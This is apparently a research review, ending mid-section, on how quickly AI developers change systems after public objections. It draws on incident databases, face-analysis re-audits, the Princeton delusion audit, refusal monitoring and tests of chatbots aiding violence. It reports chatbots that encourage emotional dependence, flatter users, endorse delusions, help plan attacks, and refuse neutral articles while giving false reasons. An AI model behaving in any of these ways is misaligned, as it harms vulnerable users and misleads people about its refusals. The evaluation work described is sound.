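**Age detection.** Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like middle-school students for seven days, in about 1,000 prompts. They mentioned locker combinations and summer camp, and finally said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched to the teen mode. OpenAI says that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks and that it doesn't rely on a stated age alone. The test was therefore too short to show that the prediction fails, but it showed that a 13-year-old can spend a week in the adult version with only the weaker protections that OpenAI says it applies before it reaches a prediction.

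**Study mode** gives hints instead of solutions, and parents can schedule it. A teenager can get around the schedule by deleting one word from the message box, or can pick "Show me the answer" from a menu. OpenAI confirmed to Fried that it deliberately lets teenagers leave the mode. This is more a disagreement about what parents should control than a defect, and it matters far less than the other issues.

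**Talking like a friend.** Under new rules for under-18s that OpenAI published with the launch, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The testers sent 168 prompts about friendship, loneliness and the chatbot itself, and in most cases the answers were practically identical before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," both in July and after the launch. This is the strongest of the five results because OpenAI's objections about linking and waiting times don't apply to it.

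Common Sense Media campaigns for chatbot laws, and its founder praised New York's law as the strongest in the country. It also takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. It did not measure how often its reviewers agreed with each other, so its subjective judgments, such as whether an answer sounds like a friend, deserve more caution than its counts of hotlines.

Still, some of the answers it printed are easy to interpret. When an account registered to a teenager asked ChatGPT for its favorite color, it answered, "Probably deep blue." If New York's ban on personal opinions means what it appears to mean, a harmless reply like that could become illegal in the state on January 1, along with the more worrying replies. OpenAI would then have a few weeks to change behavior that persisted in September despite the company's own rules.

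## What databases of incidents show

Reporters and officials followed the Grok and ChatGPT cases closely enough that almost every step has a date. Most AI failures get far less attention. Volunteers, researchers and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, have collected thousands of them in incident databases, which consist mainly of links to news articles. If these databases had reliable dates for both the objection and the change, anyone could calculate how long developers usually take. So far, researchers have mostly used them to study the simpler question of who did what after an incident.

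### How many incidents lead to a change

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. Three researchers read all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 and identified 671 in which somebody had taken a tangible step, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences. The team drew up a list of ten kinds of action from a random 200 of these, then counted how often each kind occurred in the whole collection.

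| What followed the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Legal action | 176 | 16.6% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11.4% |
| Fine, prosecution, dismissal or similar penalty | 114 | 10.8% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |
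| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4.4% |

Removals, design changes and discontinuations come closest to what users would notice as a first change. They total 280, so at most about a quarter of the incidents had a recorded change of this kind. One incident can appear in several rows, so the share is lower if some incidents had more than one of these changes.

Companies that made or ran the systems issued statements in 489 incidents and changed the design in 109. The statements included apologies, promises and denials. Tesla, for example, answered a lawsuit over a crash by publishing vehicle logs that pointed to driver error. Xiao and colleagues conclude that companies manage their public image more readily than they correct anything.

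That is probably true of some companies, but the table can't establish it. The 10.6% doesn't measure the share of faults that developers repair, because in many of these incidents a redesign would have been irrelevant. For example, Sweden's privacy authority fined the national police for using facial recognition without authorization, and a man in Massachusetts was arrested after he allegedly used AI tools to make fake nude images of a victim.

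A news report counted as evidence of public outcry only if it described people's reactions, such as a protest, a petition or a backlash on social media. More than nine in ten incidents had no recorded outcry. For most of these, the only available date from which to measure a delay would be that of the news article, and users may have complained long before it.

### How far to trust a language model's coding

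Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to do the counting. They gave it each incident's summary and linked articles and had it list who had done what. Then, for each of the ten kinds of action, they asked it whether the text explicitly mentioned an action of that kind, who had taken it, and which passage supported the answer. They told the model not to infer anything.

To check the results, three people coded 200 cases, 20 for each kind of action, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The coders agreed on actions 93% of the time. The model matched the human coding on whether an action had occurred in 87% of cases, and on who had taken it in 79%. For whether an action had occurred, it matched in 80% of the design-change cases (16 of 20) and 85% of the discontinuation cases.

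An accuracy of 80% on a balanced sample does not carry over to the full collection, where design changes are rare. If the model wrongly reported a design change in one of every five incidents that had none, it would have reported about 212 among the 1,060 incidents even if no developer had changed anything. It reported 112, so its false alarm rate must be lower than that, but the check is too small to estimate how much lower. Missed design changes would make the count too low. If the model overlooked one in just 5% of the remaining 948 incidents, the true total would rise by 47.

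The figure for design changes can't be much more precise than "roughly a tenth." The finding that statements outnumber design changes is more reliable, because the ratio is almost five to one and errors of a plausible size would not reverse it.

### Forty campaigns to stop an algorithm

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, came closer to measuring time. They searched three incident databases and the research literature, and asked experts, to find campaigns in which critics wanted an organization to abandon an algorithm altogether. They chose 40 with enough public documentation to reconstruct what had happened, and built a timeline for each. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, and the other 16 were still in use.

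Many of the 40 belonged to public bodies, which used them to allocate benefits, screen reports of child abuse or direct police patrols. Only four were chatbots, one of them Tay. Johnson and colleagues found that the campaigns tended to go through six phases:

- Discovery: people learn that the system exists, or that it does harm.
- Diagnosis: critics collect evidence, for instance by testing the system or requesting official records.
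- Dissemination: they spread their concerns through protests, social media and the press.
- Dialogue: the owner responds, whether with a denial, an argument or an admission.
- Decision: the owner repairs the system, abandons it or leaves it alone, unless a court or lawmaker decides instead.
- Death: the owner winds the system down, and the people it harmed seek redress.

A campaign can skip phases or go back to an earlier one. The time it takes varies enormously, as some of the 40 cases show:

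| System | Counted from | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, an eating disorder charity's chatbot | activist's post, May 2023 | charity announces shutdown | 2 days |
| Algorithm that set British exam grades | results announced, 2020 | new grades from teachers' assessments | about 1 week |
| Oregon's child welfare screening tool | news story, April 2022 | state decides to stop using it | 2 weeks |
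| Pittsburgh's predictive policing pilot | researchers' paper, October 2018 | city says the pilot has ended, June 2020 | at most 20 months |
| Arkansas's formula for home care hours | a patient's request to turn it off | abandoned after a court ruling | about 3 years |
| Jordan's formula for cash aid | Human Rights Watch report, June 2023 | still in use in early 2024 | at least 7 months |

Johnson and colleagues found that highly visible cases, judged by measures such as online shares and reactions, were much more likely to get a timely answer. Change often followed press coverage. Oregon had been testing its tool for four years when the Associated Press reported that such tools could worsen racial disparities in child welfare. Senator Ron Wyden immediately contacted the state's human services department with questions about bias, and the department decided to stop two weeks after the story.

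Public attention probably speeds up changes, as it did for GPT-4o. But Johnson and colleagues reached their finding by comparing timelines of cases they had selected, so they can't say how much time attention saves. Some of the speed that seems to come from publicity may come from the kind of system that attracts it. For example, when a chatbot gives dieting tips to people with eating disorders, people can easily share its replies, and the developer can easily switch it off.

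The comparison suggests other reasons for a long delay. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organizations used on other people, who often did not know an algorithm was involved. Standalone products such as chatbots were also easier to drop than systems built into an agency's routine. After the ruling in Arkansas, officials had to rush to find another way to assess patients. Missouri avoided much of this trouble by publishing its home care formula before using it. Outside researchers then found that the formula would cut care for a large group of residents.

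Cases that a court or regulator ended all took much longer than the others, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for Medicaid patients spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement. Critics usually sue when the owner has refused to make changes, so these cases would have been slow anyway. Lawsuits can also win things that a viral post can't. The Idaho patients got their original care budgets back. In Arkansas, three plaintiffs received $460,000 in a settlement, though hundreds of other patients got no compensation.

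The date a legal case ends can also be misleading, because the company may already have changed its practice. The drugstore chain Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition after a Reuters investigation in 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission banned it from using the technology in 2023. Measuring the delay up to the ban would overstate it by three years.

### Official answers and denials

The AI Incident Database, which is separate from the AIAAIC repository, has official responses for only a tiny share of its incidents. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports that its editors had tagged as official responses and found that only five contained an official, unprompted statement from a developer or operator. One was Microsoft's apology for Tay, and another came from the maker of a security robot that had run into a toddler. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, lawmakers and others,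 or quoted what a company had told a reporter. Twenty-one of the tagged reports were about fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school, though nobody had identified who made or ran the tool.

The editors had hoped that developers would submit technical explanations, as airlines do after accidents, so that others could avoid the same mistakes. None of the 163 reports seems to have been submitted by a developer. Even the five official statements expressed an intention to learn without explaining what the company would do differently.

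One database contains five official statements and the other contains 541 statements, but most of the difference is probably a matter of definition. Xiao and colleagues counted any public statement by those responsible, including a denial or a sentence given to a journalist. Companies do talk about incidents, but they seldom volunteer the full account an outsider would need to date a repair.

Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial prolongs harm, drawing on Nancy Leveson's theory of safety engineering. In this theory, regulators constrain a company, the company constrains its system, and information about faults travels back up the same chain. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing or when the information is missing, wrong or late. A company that denies a problem interrupts the flow of information and delays the correction.

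The researchers found denial or avoidance in only 3.3% to 4.4% of the records they classified, depending on the database. They consider this an undercount, with good reason, because journalists rarely write articles about a company's failure to respond.

Nobody has measured how much denial delays a fix. When an activist posted Tessa's harmful advice, a vice president of the charity publicly accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation after an outcry. The charity still announced the shutdown within two days of the post. Epic, which sells hospital software, took longer to change its model for predicting sepsis. After outside researchers found that the model missed its advertised accuracy, a spokesperson pointed out that hospitals could adjust it themselves. Epic later rebuilt it completely. Denial seems to cause little delay when thousands of people can see the evidence for themselves,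 and more when only specialists can check it.

### Why the records give no average delay

Popchanovska and colleagues assembled the largest collection of incident records, with 9,705 entries from three databases. But no one has derived a reliable average delay from such records, and more entries of the same kind would not help.

Reporters choose surprising or controversial cases, and volunteers then submit a small fraction of those to incident databases, almost all in English. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and many of the reports on police systems came from a small team of the database's own editors. One prolific contributor described searching for further articles on an incident only until they offered nothing new or time ran out. The database could therefore easily lack an article about a repair six months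 later.

Drawing incidents from news coverage can distort the average delay in either direction. Suppose developers fix 60 of 100 faults within two days, before any reporter notices, and never fix another 30 that only a few users complain about. The other ten become news and take an average of three weeks to fix. A database of those ten would show an average delay of three weeks and omit both the quick fixes and the faults that were never fixed.

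Dates are often missing or too coarse. Johnson and colleagues recorded events by month and year, which is precise enough for a lawsuit but would reduce Tessa's two days to zero, since the post and the shutdown both fall in May 2023. Popchanovska and colleagues used only the first article that the database linked for each entry. If a company fixes a problem a month after that article appears, the article will contain the objection but not the repair. Their method therefore favors quick responses and anything that a company announces right away.

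Fixes made quietly leave no recorded date. In an October 2022 interview, Jordan's social protection agency told Human Rights Watch that it had stopped using its formula to set the amount of aid after people complained that this was arbitrary and confusing. The timeline dates the interview but not the complaints or the change. Pittsburgh announced that its policing pilot had ended but did not say when. Both Xiao and colleagues and Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that their counts would miss changes that a company does not disclose.

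Some recorded actions are only promises. Popchanovska and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to extract the reported responses and sort them into 32 categories, which did not separate announced plans from completed steps. They also checked 375 extracted statements against the original articles and found that 87% were faithful. Most of the others had lost a qualification or an attribution, so a company's claim to have acted could be recorded as fact. One record concerned ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons, but it received the label for restricting a system because its article also mentioned Apple suspending a news summary tool.

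A company may also keep a promise only temporarily. The technology site CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after errors turned up in many of them. By February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. A count of responses would include the January correction but might omit the reversal.

Unfinished cases are also common, making up 16 of the 40 campaigns that Johnson and colleagues studied. Leaving them out makes owners look quicker than they are. A case classed as abandoned can also be unfinished, because Johnson and colleagues counted an algorithm as abandoned if one place had given it up. The policing software PredPol met that definition while dozens of cities still had contracts for it.

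The largest collection doesn't distinguish between unresolved cases and missing information. For 2,803 of the 9,705 entries, the model returned "No mitigation taken". Some of those companies may have done nothing, others may have acted after the article appeared, and some articles did not describe an AI incident. Popchanovska and colleagues leave the duration of harm to future work, which would require following each incident well beyond its first article.

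### Looking for complaints on social media

A proposal from October 2026 would bypass the newspapers. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for harms in what people post on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. Most of the team works at Google. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and had a small Gemini model process them in several steps:

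1. Keep only posts that describe harm or serious worry caused by AI. This left about 575,000.
2. Note who was affected and how severe the author seemed to consider the harm, along with a few other details, and summarize each post.
3. Extract short descriptions of the problems, such as "API token leaks", and merge those that mean the same thing.
4. Arrange the most common ones into a list of harms, which came to 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
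5. Assign every post to the list and count how each category grows or shrinks over time.

The counts follow known events closely. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over an AI companion that a company had changed or removed. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. They rose slightly when Character.AI introduced its age limits. Other posts came from people whose photographs someone had altered with a widely used AI tool to remove their clothing. The method can therefore find victims who were not the company's customers, whom ordinary product feedback tends to miss.

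Rowe and colleagues say that this shortens the detection of harms "from months to days". That is plausible compared with waiting for experts to revise a list of risks, but less convincing compared with what companies already notice. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within about a day, so a weekly count of Reddit posts would have arrived too late to matter. The team also analyzed stored posts after the fact, and has yet to show that a developer using the method would have learned of a fault sooner than it did.

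A steady count of complaints is most likely to help with faults that badly affect a few people and don't affect anyone else. When Anthropic misrouted some requests to Claude in August 2025, it mistook the early reports for ordinary complaints. A steady count would at least have given it a normal level to compare them with. Even then, a rise might have been hard to detect, because 45% of the posts in the collection express general frustration with AI products.

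The filter also makes mistakes. Human reviewers checked 100 posts, half of which the model had accepted, and agreed with 70% of the acceptances. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts don't describe an AI harm. The team chose a loose filter to avoid losing unusual complaints, and reports that it caught 97% of the real ones in the check. That figure overstates the share caught overall, because the check included equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, while the model rejects far more than it accepts. Judging from the reported scores, one of the 50 rejected posts was a real complaint. If the same rate held for the roughly five million posts that the team discarded, about 100,000 complaints would be missing and the share caught would be closer to 80%. Both percentages depend on that single post, so the evidence for either is weak.

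Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that a filter can't detect a harm until the people affected post about it, and some never will. An applicant may not know that software rejected her, and Adam Raine's parents learned about his conversations with ChatGPT only after he died. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Over 70% of the posts concern harm to the person posting, so harms spread thinly across a society hardly appear. The team's list fully covered 13 of the 24 kinds of AI risk on an expert list, partly covered eight, and missed three, including the concentration of power.

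Faster detection also shortens only the time before the developer learns of a problem. The collection averages more than 1,000 posts a day, and someone at the company still has to decide which are true, which are serious and what to do about them. Rowe and colleagues don't claim their method prescribes a fix. The method would have done little about Grok, because xAI already knew in May 2025 that people were using it to undress women in photographs, and the large restrictions came eight months later.

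## Tests of whether the behavior itself changed

Company statements and news reports can show when a change was made, but not whether the system now behaves differently. To find that out, someone has to run the same test before and after the change. Outsiders seldom manage this because the old version is often no longer available by the time anyone thinks to test it.

### Face analysis software, tested twice

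The best early example is a test of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs in April and May 2017, from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, sorted by gender and skin tone. Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of the collection but accounted for at least 61% of each program's mistakes. *Gender Shades* reports error rates of 0.8% or less for men with lighter skin.

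The researchers sent their results to the companies on December 19, 2017, without naming any company. The New York Times reported the results with names on February 9, 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Counted from the Times article, one of the first public mentions of the findings, the delays were 14, 137 and 138 days. Microsoft announced its improvements on June 26 (Corbett and Vanian, 2018, *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*). IBM and Microsoft both pointed to their training data, so the fix probably required new photographs and retraining.

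In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on August 21, 2018, about 15 months after the original. They used the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
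| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 31.4% |

IBM had published a much lower error rate for its new version, 3.46% for darker-skinned women. It had counted only the answers in which the program was at least 99% confident, whereas the outside test counted every answer. Both figures may be correct, but only the outside one is comparable with the 2017 result.

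The comparison shows that the three named products improved a great deal on this task. There is also fairly strong evidence that the study caused the improvement, because IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions. The companies the study had not named did worse. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once puts pressure on all of them, since none wants to be the last to improve.

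Amazon and Kairos are weaker evidence than they seem because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they could have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. Kairos had also discussed the first study in public, so it is a poor example of a company the publicity did not reach.

The named companies might also have improved mainly on photographs like these. The researchers had not shared the collection, but a company could have rebuilt it from the information in their paper. Progress on guessing gender also does not carry over to other uses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for white ones.

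### The Princeton audit of ChatGPT

Chatbots are harder to test in this way because some faults appear only in long conversations. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied one of these, the encouragement of delusions and conspiracy theories. The team, most of it at Princeton University, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 as follows:

1. They took 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, an existing automated test. In some, the user seemed to be becoming manic. Others raised conspiracy theories about vaccines, UFOs or control of the weather.
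2. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. Its instructions described a trusting "seeker" who could be led into delusional thinking but should not start it.
3. Research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the answers back, for 20 turns. The team also ran the same kind of conversation through OpenAI's API.
4. Two assistants graded each answer for four bad behaviors and four good ones, and gave every instance a strength from 1 to 3. GPT-5 graded the answers too, as a check.

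Testing 14 openings on two models through two interfaces produced 56 conversations and 1,120 answers. An answer's score is the sum of the strengths of the behaviors in it. For example, two mild compliments (1 each) and one strong endorsement of a delusion (3) would give a score of 5 for bad behavior. The table shows the human graders' average scores.

| Average score per answer | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
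|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Treating a delusion as true | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Flattery | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All good behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Disagreeing with the user | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

In the chat interface, which most people use, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behavior. The gap is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 14 conversations per model. The rise in good behavior is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

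GPT-5 still flattered the user a lot. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as nearly one flattering remark per answer, but their score counts a strong remark up to three times, so the real number is probably lower. GPT-5 and GPT-4o suggested outside help about equally often in the chat interface. GPT-5 did so more toward the end, when a person in trouble would need it most, while GPT-4o did so mostly at the start, peaking at the fourth turn, and less as the conversation got worse.

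Some answers were alarming. In a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering, then a fake company denial. GPT-5 accepted a story that made little sense. The simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, apparently while typing to GPT-5, which replied encouragingly throughout.

The human graders often disagreed. Their scores had a correlation of 0.41 across all eight behaviors, where 1 is perfect, and only 0.09 for harmful advice. The main results stayed the same whichever grader the team used, so the overall comparison is more reliable than the scores for any single behavior. The test also left out ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which Kirgis and colleagues suspect makes delusions worse.

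Testing only through the API would have shown GPT-5 to be better by a factor of 6.5 instead of 3.3. OpenAI's documentation describes the API versions tested as the ones used in ChatGPT. The gap may exist partly because ChatGPT routed sensitive conversations to other models, while Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API did the same. If routing contributed to the gap, some of the answers they recorded for GPT-4o in the chat interface came from a different model.

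### One name, two opposite results

The same audit includes a second comparison that bears more directly on delays. SpiralBench had tested GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025, shortly after its release. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same endpoint (the same model name in the same API) in early October and compared the results on the 14 openings that both tests had used, with GPT-5 as the grader.

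In August, the endpoint's score for bad behavior was about ten times its score for good behavior. By October, the good score was higher by a similar margin. Human graders also scored good behavior higher in October, but by a smaller margin, 5.05 to 1.95. GPT-4o's results through the API hardly changed between August and October, so a difference in how the two groups ran the test is unlikely to explain the reversal.

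The endpoint's name includes the word "latest", and OpenAI says it points to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses, so some change was likely, though its size may be surprising. OpenAI released its October 3 update for users in distress about the same week as the second test, so the test may have detected the effect of that update. But there were only two measurements, about seven weeks apart, so the change could also have happened at any time between them.

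Kirgis and colleagues go further and write that such instability makes safety testing "practically for naught". That seems too strong, because a test still describes the system on the day it was run, and running two tests revealed a large improvement that a single test would have missed. But neither the developer nor its critics can treat results from August as a description of the product in October.

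### Why timing does not prove cause

GPT-5 behaved better after a period of intense public criticism. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that companies' policy choices can influence the behavior, but the timing does not show that the criticism caused the change.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI 19 days after GPT-5 came out, so their suit can't have affected how the model behaved at launch, but it could have affected the version that the Princeton team tested in October. The complaints behind the GPT-4o rollback came early enough to influence GPT-5, but OpenAI's staff had already been discussing sycophancy.

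A model can also improve for reasons unrelated to objections. Suppose people complained about flattery, and a new model flatters users 60% less than the old one. If it also makes 55% fewer arithmetic mistakes, which nobody had complained about, general progress might account for most of both improvements. A test that measured only flattery would overstate the effect of the complaints.

The objections to ChatGPT's flattery and to the loss of GPT-4o's warmth also implied opposite changes. On October 14, Sam Altman announced a coming version that could have a personality more like the one people had liked in GPT-4o. Someone could have described either a colder or a warmer ChatGPT after that as a response to the public.

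Some cases have better evidence than timing. A company may say what prompted a change, as IBM and Microsoft did. A change may also match a specific demand so closely that no other explanation is plausible, as with the form OpenAI added for Italy's data protection authority. Internal documents would often show why a company acted. Without any of these, even a short delay only suggests that the objection caused the change.

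### Measuring refusals every two weeks

A test that is already running when people object avoids part of this problem, because it records how the system behaved beforehand. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that does this for refusals. It uses 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 topics, such as gun policy, abortion and the death penalty. About every two weeks, it sends each article to several models with the instruction "repeat after me" and records which articles they refuse to repeat.

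Wikipedia articles are a sensible test of refusals because their tone is neutral and few of them should break a company's rules. In 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% on topics that China censors.

The system found two changes that OpenAI had not announced:

- Israel. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's refusals did not increase.
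- Abortion. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%. About a week later, GPT-4.1's reached 30%.

These percentages are based on very few articles. GPT-5's jump to 20% came from two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Language models' responses also vary from one attempt to the next, so Dai and colleagues reran several prompts 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated article on skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular rounds.

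If a model refuses an article three times in four, two single attempts will give different results 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) even if the developer has changed nothing, so comparing single attempts is an unreliable way to date a change. In the September reruns, GPT-4.1 consistently refused articles on abortion, but its refusal rate in August is unknown because nobody ran 100 attempts then. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased, which seems right.

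Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause of GPT-5's refusals. The timing might suggest that OpenAI was reacting to a bill Texas legislators passed on September 3, which let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication. A stricter general rule on medical instructions would explain the refusals equally well, because they mentioned dosages and dangerous procedures.

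A model's own explanation for a refusal is poor evidence too. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. It gave this reason for refusing to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it had repeated longer texts in more than 380 instances.

GPT-5's low refusal rate fits OpenAI's announcement that the model would refuse less often. But the rate may understate how often the model refuses, because AI Watchman does not count answers that seem to comply but replace or remove part of the text without saying so. A developer could therefore lower the rate by switching from open refusals to hidden ones.

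AI Watchman can also miss the quickest corrections, because an episode as short as the GPT-4o rollback could begin and end between two rounds.

### A test of help with violence

Published tests usually measure a system once. For example, in November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested whether ten chatbots would help plan violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they collected more than 700 answers and published the results on March 11, 2026.

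Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in all of its answers and Meta AI in 97%. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in most cases, and Claude discouraged the attack in 76% of its answers.

Companies answered that newer versions were better. This may well be true, since at least ten weeks had passed between the last tests and publication, and Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to minors on November 25, partway through the testing period. But the answer is also convenient, because careful tests take weeks to run and check, and a company that updates its models every few months can almost always say that the results are out of date.

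Critics and companies could easily settle the dispute by rerunning the same 18 scenarios on the new versions. A company that made this claim could do so within days and publish the answers. Until someone does, the test is good evidence of how the chatbots behaved in late 2025 but gives little indication of how quickly anyone fixed them.

### What outsiders can learn about a served model

Even when a test is repeated, the tester may not know which version of the model they used. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard uses 29 questions to assess how much developers disclose about this, such as whether a company gives its versions stable names, publishes its changes, or links its safety evaluations to the models that customers receive. Nine developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

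The developers did well on documents and badly on anything that would let an outsider check them:

| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model versions | 9 |
| Release notes or a list of changes | 8 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Warnings in those notes about changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| The exact version that it evaluated | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
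| A way to match the model in service to its evaluation | 0 |

Published test results cannot always be matched to a specific version of a model. OpenAI's forty-page safety document for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated versions, such as one from August 7, 2025, and the document does not identify which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases in 19 months. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

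Developers could let testers detect changes to a model by giving each version a code computed from its contents, as Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, does for each deployment. A tester who records the code can compare it with the current one months later to see whether the model has changed. The code would still need to cover the system prompt, filters and routing.

Contracts are another obstacle, because six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for tests in the public interest, along with three disclosure rules. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in its answers would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would go into a public log. The log would be most useful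 for measuring delays because it would contain the date of the first change.

The scores call for some caution because one person assigned them, though a co-author then checked the evidence. They also measure disclosure rather than conduct, so a company could score well without fixing any faults, and one that fixed them quickly could still score badly.

### How to measure a delay properly

A good measurement would combine the strengths of these studies. It would need the following:

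- A baseline. Testing has to start before anyone objects, on a broad set of behaviors, because nobody knows which one will cause the next protest.
- The real product. Testers should use the chatbot as customers do, and record the date, the account type and every version name they can see.
- Enough repetition. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40%, a test needs nearly 400 answers in each round.
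- Short intervals. A test every two weeks can't date a change more precisely than two weeks. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, daily tests would be reasonable.
- Secret questions. Some prompts should stay private so that a developer can't train its model to pass them.
- Comparisons. The same test should cover faults that nobody has complained about, and rival products that have escaped criticism.
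- Dated objections. Someone has to search for the earliest complaint separately, without knowing when the behavior changed, so that the result doesn't influence the choice of starting date.

An invented example shows what the comparisons add. Before a protest, chatbot A encourages delusions in 40% of test answers and chatbot B in 38%. People protest only about A. Three months later, the figures are 10% for A and 30% for B. A improved by 30 percentage points and B by 8, so 22 points are left for the protest and anything else that only A's developer did. If B's developer also responded to the protest, subtracting B's improvement understates the protest's effect. The same problem arises in treating Kairos as unaffected by the face analysis study.

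Doing all this by hand would take a lot of labor. The Princeton team needed 17 research assistants to grade 56 conversations. Automated grading could do much of this work, since GPT-5's scores agreed with each human grader's slightly better than the two humans' scores agreed with each other. It might be practical to run automated tests daily and have people do a smaller check in the real chat interface every month. Developers could do this most easily because they know exactly when they change something, but outsiders would still need to be able to verify the results.

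The tests should also continue long after the first improvement. If a study of Grok had ended in June 2025, a month after Grok began refusing to undress people in photographs, its results might well have wrongly suggested that the fix was lasting.

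## Deadlines for fixing and reporting faults in software security and AI law

Even a well-designed test can't show when an AI company first heard of a fault. Records are better in software security, where the dates of flaw reports and vendor fixes are known and some programs publish both. Lawmakers have recently begun to set deadlines for AI as well, though mostly for reporting incidents rather than repairing systems.

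### How coordinated disclosure works

Anyone who finds a security flaw faces a dilemma. Publishing it helps attackers, but keeping quiet lets the vendor ignore it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately, usually with an input or procedure that triggers it.
2. The vendor gets a fixed time to release a fix, commonly 90 days.
3. The finder publishes the details once the fix is out, or when the time runs out.

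Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that this works only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. They cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year, or about 1.4% over 90 days. AI may be making that assumption unsafe. The public register of software flaws grew by 89,749 entries in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, and AI systems that search code for flaws are a likely reason.

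### How long software fixes take

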